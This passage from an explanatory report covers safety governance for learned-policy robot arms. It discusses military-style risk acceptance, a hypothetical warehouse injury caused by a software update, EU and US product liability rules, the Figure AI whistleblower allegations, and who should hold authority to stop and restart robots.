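Military programs fill this gap by specifying which official may accept each level of risk. The US Department of Defense's *Standard Practice for System Safety*, known as MIL-STD-882E, combines severity and probability into four levels: low, medium, serious and high. The department's 2013 rules, quoted in a 2014 presentation from the defense industry association NDIA, let a program manager accept low and medium risks. Serious risks go to the program executive officer, who oversees several programs, and high risks to the component acquisition executive, who heads purchasing for a whole service such as the Navy. The responsible official must accept the risk before anyone is exposed to it.

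For serious and high risks, a representative of the system's future users must also formally agree. According to another NDIA presentation, an acceptance is valid only for a given configuration, set of operating parameters and environment. If accident reports or user feedback later show that a hazard is more dangerous than people thought, someone has to accept the revised risk.

A warehouse company could copy this scheme. For example, MIL-STD-882E would class an injury that permanently damages a packer's hand as "critical", the second most severe of its four categories. Using the sample probability bands in the standard's appendix would give the following levels, shown with illustrative job titles.

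| Chance of the injury over one arm's life | Risk level | Who must accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1% | Medium | Automation lead |
| 0.1% to 1% | Serious | Operations director, with the written agreement of the packers' safety representative |
| 1% or more | High | Chief executive, with the same agreement |

Suppose the arm works 100 hours a week for ten years, or 52,000 hours. At the claimed rate of one harmful contact per 10,000 hours, it will make about five. If one harmful contact in 1,000 causes permanent damage, the chance of such damage over the arm's life is about 0.5%, which the operations director can accept. If the contact rate triples, the chance rises to about 1.6%, which is more than the director has the authority to accept. The arm must then slow down or stop until engineers reduce the risk or the chief executive accepts it.

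This gives a breached safety indicator a consequence inside the company, but it also gives managers a reason to prefer low estimates. The original risk would already be high if one contact in 400 caused permanent damage instead of one in 1,000, and few sites have enough injuries to tell those two rates apart. Someone other than the person who wants the signature should therefore make the estimate.

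For a director who accepts the risk of one robot arm, a 0.5% chance of a permanently damaged hand is remote, but the manufacturer, with 200 arms in service, should expect about one such injury. The manufacturer therefore needs its own risk acceptance for the whole fleet, signed at a higher level than any one site would require.

The arm's manufacturer and its customers don't share a single chain of command, as they would in a military program. The manufacturer can't order a customer's chief executive to sign a risk acceptance, and the customer can't see the manufacturer's other sites. The scheme works only if the purchase contract requires both companies to exchange their risk estimates and to tell each other when an acceptance lapses. The packers' representative's agreement shows that the people exposed to the risk knew about it and had a chance to object, but it doesn't waive anyone's legal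 rights, so an injured packer can still claim compensation.

### An update that passed its gate

A single robot arm may involve six parties. A policy developer trains the network, and a robot maker builds the arm and distributes the software. An integrator installs it, and a site operator runs the warehouse and employs the packers. A remote operator watches alarms and can take over. An insurer covers some of the losses. One company may fill several of these roles.

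Suppose that in March the site operator needs more room and puts a second packing table on the left side of the arm. The supervisor who orders the change joined after the installation and has never seen the handover file. Nothing happens for two months, because the arm almost never swings left under version 13 of the policy.

In May the policy developer releases version 14, which takes shorter paths around tall packages and often swings left. It passes 200 bench trials and a week on ten arms, none with anyone working on the left. The robot maker installs it overnight at every site. On the third day, the arm breaks two fingers of a packer at the new table on its left. The arm stays inside its permitted workspace, so the fallback controller does not intervene, and the light curtain does not cover that side.

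| Party | What it knew | What it controlled | What it should have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy developer | Version 14 moves differently | Training and the promotion gate | Report where the arm now spends its time, as well as its success rate |
| Robot maker | Which sites would receive version 14 | Distribution of updates and the arm's speed limits | Check each site's layout before installing a version that uses new space |
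| Integrator | The left side has no light curtain | The original safeguards | Guard that side if practicable, instead of relying on a line in a file |
| Site operator | Packers now work on the left | Layout, staffing and training | Ask for a new assessment before moving the table |
| Remote operator | Two alarms the day before, when the arm slowed beside the table | Pausing and restarting the arm | Report the alarms to the site instead of clearing them because the picks succeeded |
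| Insurer | The layout described when the policy was renewed in January | Price and conditions of cover | Pay valid claims, and make clear which changes the operator must report |

The last column describes a sensible division of work, which may not match each party's legal duties. The operator and the robot maker had the best chances to prevent the injury, because the operator had a written warning and only the robot maker could hold back version 14 at one site while installing it at another.

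The operations director had accepted the risk of version 13 with the left side clear, but nobody had accepted the combination of the new version and the moved table that caused the injury. Under the military rule, moving the table ended the director's acceptance, and the new version would also have ended it, but no one compared the signed record with the actual setup at the bench.

As an easy fix, the robot maker could ask each operator for a current photograph of the bench before installing a version that moves through new space, and leave version 13 in place wherever the layout has changed or nobody replies. Some sites would wait longer for improvements, and the maker would have to keep version 13 in working order, which it should do anyway in case it needs to roll back.

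After the injury, the site can stop its own arm immediately, but only the robot maker can find out where else people work on the arm's left. The maker should return the fleet to a version that avoids that side, or block the space in software, before anyone has settled who was at fault.

### What the new EU directive changes

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 product liability rules for products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. As before, a maker is liable for harm from a defective product even if it wasn't careless. The injured person has to show the damage, the defect and the causal link between them.

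The EU's definition of a product now includes software. Under Recital 13, a developer of software, including an AI system, should count as a manufacturer, according to DataGuidance's *EU* (2024). The policy developer could therefore be liable alongside the robot maker. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains that the maker of a defective component is liable if the component made the product defective and was built in or connected under the product manufacturer's control. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, but a robot maker that builds it into an arm is liable if the arm is defective.

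Under the old rules, a maker could escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it put the product on the market. The most important change for robots is that this defense no longer applies if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the maker's control. According to the *EU Product Liability Directive 101 chart*, control includes being able to supply updates, directly or through another company. A maker that can update a robot arm's software after sale therefore can't escape liability for a software defect by showing that the arm was safe when it left the factory.

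The directive doesn't itself oblige anyone to supply updates. According to Recital 31 of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU law on the security of connected products, a maker could be liable if a lack of security updates causes damage (Prighter, *Recital 31*). The maker is generally not liable for a missing fix if it offered the update and the owner didn't install it.

These rules might give a company a reason to sell robot arms that it cannot update, since that would limit its liability for later changes. The company would still be liable for defects present at the sale, however, and would have no quick way to correct them. Once the Cyber Resilience Act's main duties apply in December 2027, makers of most connected products will also have to provide security updates.

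Courts must also consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. Under one recital, a maker that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior should remain liable for harm the behavior causes. So if an arm adapts at the packing bench and starts to swing over the walkway, the maker can't blame the harm on what the arm learned there. Liability is less clear when a warehouse retrains the policy on its own data. If the warehouse does this without the maker's consent and changes the risk substantially, it may count as the manufacturer of the altered arm. If the maker offers the retraining as a service, the change probably remains within the maker's control.

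### Who would pay the packer

If the injury happened in the EU with an arm sold under the new rules, the packer could claim against the robot maker, the policy developer and perhaps the integrator, which may count as the manufacturer of the whole installation. A court would ask whether the arm provided the safety that people are entitled to expect, including in uses the maker could reasonably foresee. A misplaced table is easy to foresee, but the handover file warned against it, so the claim could fail.

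If the court found a defect, the operator's mistake would not reduce what the maker owed the packer. The maker could try to recover a share from the operator afterwards under national law. A contract between the companies can decide how they divide the cost, but it cannot limit the packer's claim. The directive does not cover damage to property used only for business, so the warehouse would need a contract claim or insurance for its crushed stock.

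The outcome could depend on the maker's records. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. If the maker doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the damage, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the presumed fact is likely. The maker can rebut these presumptions, but here it would need version 14's trial results, the arm's logs from that day and the record of which file was running. Keeping only the latest weights is therefore a legal risk as well as a technical one.

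An EU directive works through national law, and member states had until 9 December 2026 to adopt the laws for this one, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. If a state is late, an injured person there generally can't rely directly on the directive against a private company. Courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they can't rewrite a statute that excludes software. A maker can normally avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, but states may remove this defense in some cases, so national laws will differ here too. That choice could matter a great deal for learned policies, whose failures often surprise their own developers.

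### Product liability and workplace duties in the United States

US product liability is mostly state law, so the right-hand column below describes common rules with many exceptions.

| Issue | New EU rules | Common US rules |
|---|---|---|
| Software | A product in its own right | Part of the robot it runs on. Courts differ on software sold alone |
| Proving a bad design | Safety fell short of what people are entitled to expect, with presumptions to help the claimant | In many states, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk |
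| Danger that appears after sale | The maker answers for software and updates while it keeps control | Courts usually judge the design as of the sale. Many states add a duty to warn of dangers found later |
| Claim against the employer | National law decides, and accident insurance often replaces a lawsuit | Workers' compensation usually replaces a lawsuit |

In the American version of the case, the packer would receive workers' compensation without proving that anyone was at fault, but usually couldn't sue the warehouse for more. Her lawyer would instead sue the robot maker and the policy developer, and could argue that version 14 was a new product whose design should be judged as of May. A second light curtain, or a software block on the left side, would be an obvious alternative design. The maker would point to the warning and the table. In many states the jury could reduce the award for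 the employer's share of the fault, even though the packer can't collect that share from the employer.

Workplace safety law is separate from compensation. US employers must keep the workplace free of recognized hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA, the workplace regulator, has no standard specifically for robots, so it relies on this general duty and on older rules about guarding machines. It can fine the warehouse for leaving the left side open, but the money goes to the government. The *Guide for Risk Assessment* from BG ETEM, a German statutory accident insurer, describes how EU law separates the machinery maker's obligations from the employer's duty to meet minimum safety requirements for the equipment its workers use.

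Insurers can reinforce these duties in advance. An insurer with claims from 50 warehouses may notice that injuries follow layout changes, and could require a new assessment before it covers work at a table that has been moved. But it often learns of a danger only after someone files a claim. If it refuses to pay because the operator didn't report moving the table, the packer's compensation may depend on whether the law guarantees payment despite the refusal.

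### A safety engineer's allegations against Figure AI

Someone inside the robot company usually sees a growing risk before regulators or insurers do. Robert Gruendel, a former safety engineer at the US humanoid robot developer Figure AI, alleges that the company fired him for raising safety risks. He sued in federal court in California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). His claims about the robots and his dismissal remain allegations, and Figure denies them.

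Gruendel joined the company in October 2024. Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* recounts his allegation that he found no formal safety procedures, incident-reporting system or process for assessing the robots' risks. In July 2025 he ran impact tests on the Figure 02 humanoid. He says it hit with twenty times the force at which people start to feel pain, and he estimates that this was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull.

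Gruendel also alleges that nobody tracked near misses. Most accounts describe an incident in which a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator beside an employee and left a quarter-inch-deep gash in its steel door. Landymore reports in *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs* that Gruendel set up an anonymous survey for injuries and near misses, and that some employees brought their concerns to him directly.

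Accounts of the emergency stop differ. Gizmodo describes an effort to add a stop button for the robots in the workplace, which the company at first supported and then largely abandoned. Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025) and DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025) report instead that the company dropped the stop's certification. A stop button can work without being certified, but there is then less evidence that it will work when part of the circuit fails.

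Another allegation has weaker support. *The Perils of Accelerationism* (Pascal's Chatbot Q&As), a ChatGPT-written summary of the complaint, states that the risk assessment approved for home use did not reflect the new impact data. The press accounts named here don't mention this. If the summary is accurate and nobody tracked near misses, the company would have lacked current information on both the severity and the likelihood of an injury, which any risk assessment combines.

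Figure dismissed Gruendel on 2 September 2025, a few weeks after giving him a raise. He says the company cited a change in business direction. A spokesperson later told CNBC that Figure had dismissed him for poor performance and called his claims "falsehoods that Figure will thoroughly discredit in court". Thubron reports in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* that Gruendel wants a jury trial and damages, including punitive damages. No public report shows that a court has ruled on the facts.

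A ruling might not settle whether the robots were dangerous. DDG explains that the suit rests on California's protections for employees who report what they reasonably believe to be violations of law, complain about working conditions, or try to uphold public safety. Under one of these laws, dismissing someone within 90 days of a protected complaint is presumed to be retaliation unless the employer rebuts the presumption. Gruendel could therefore win even if his force estimates were too high, or lose despite correct measurements if Figure had another reason to dismiss him.

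### Should the person who can order a stop be independent?

Gruendel was a senior engineer with access to the chief executive, but he says he could only recommend changes. He also says that their weekly safety meetings became monthly and then quarterly, and that some of his messages went unanswered. Whether or not his account is accurate, a company could give its safety lead direct access to the chief executive without giving that person the power to stop a robot.

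People who want an independent decision-maker point to incentives. A product manager whose bonus depends on installing version 14 by June will tend to read an ambiguous log as harmless, often without intending to deceive anyone. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, the investigation board recommended that NASA establish an independent technical authority, funded directly by headquarters and with no responsibility for schedules or program costs. The functional-safety standard IEC 61508 similarly requires assessors to be more independent as the possible consequences become more serious, ranging from a separate person to a separate organization.

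Product engineers argue, as developers do to regulators, that the people who built the policy understand it best and can act fastest. If a safety lead needlessly parks 1,000 arms for one day each quarter, at $300,000 a day for all of them, the company loses $1.2 million a year. A separate safety office can also make the product team feel less responsible, since engineers may leave every doubt for the office to resolve. The office also depends on the team for its data, so a hostile team can keep it uninformed without refusing an order.

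Speed matters most when stopping a robot, so a company can let several people do it. The company can be stricter about who returns the robot to service, where the decision-maker's independence matters most.

| Action | Who can order it alone | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop one arm | Anyone beside it | Shift lead, after checking the cause |
| Cap the fleet's speed or hold an update | On-call product engineer or safety lead | Both, in writing |
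| Park the fleet | On-call product engineer or safety lead | Safety lead, on evidence from the product team |

If the restart means accepting a higher risk, an executive whose rank matches that risk must also sign. The chief executive may need a way to overrule a safety lead who is plainly wrong, but should have to give written reasons and send them to the board and affected customers. Each site operator should also be able to keep its own robot arms parked after the manufacturer has cleared the fleet to restart, because only the operator can see where its packers are standing.

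The safety lead's independence depends on details that an organization chart doesn't show. The board, not the head of product, should decide the safety lead's pay and dismissal. The safety lead also needs direct access to the raw logs and should not receive a bonus tied to shipments or picks per hour. A start-up with eight engineers can't support a separate safety department, but it can hire an outside engineer to approve restarts and leave emergency stops to its own staff. The company should not be able to end that engineer's contract during a dispute, because it could then replace anyone who refuses to approve a restart.
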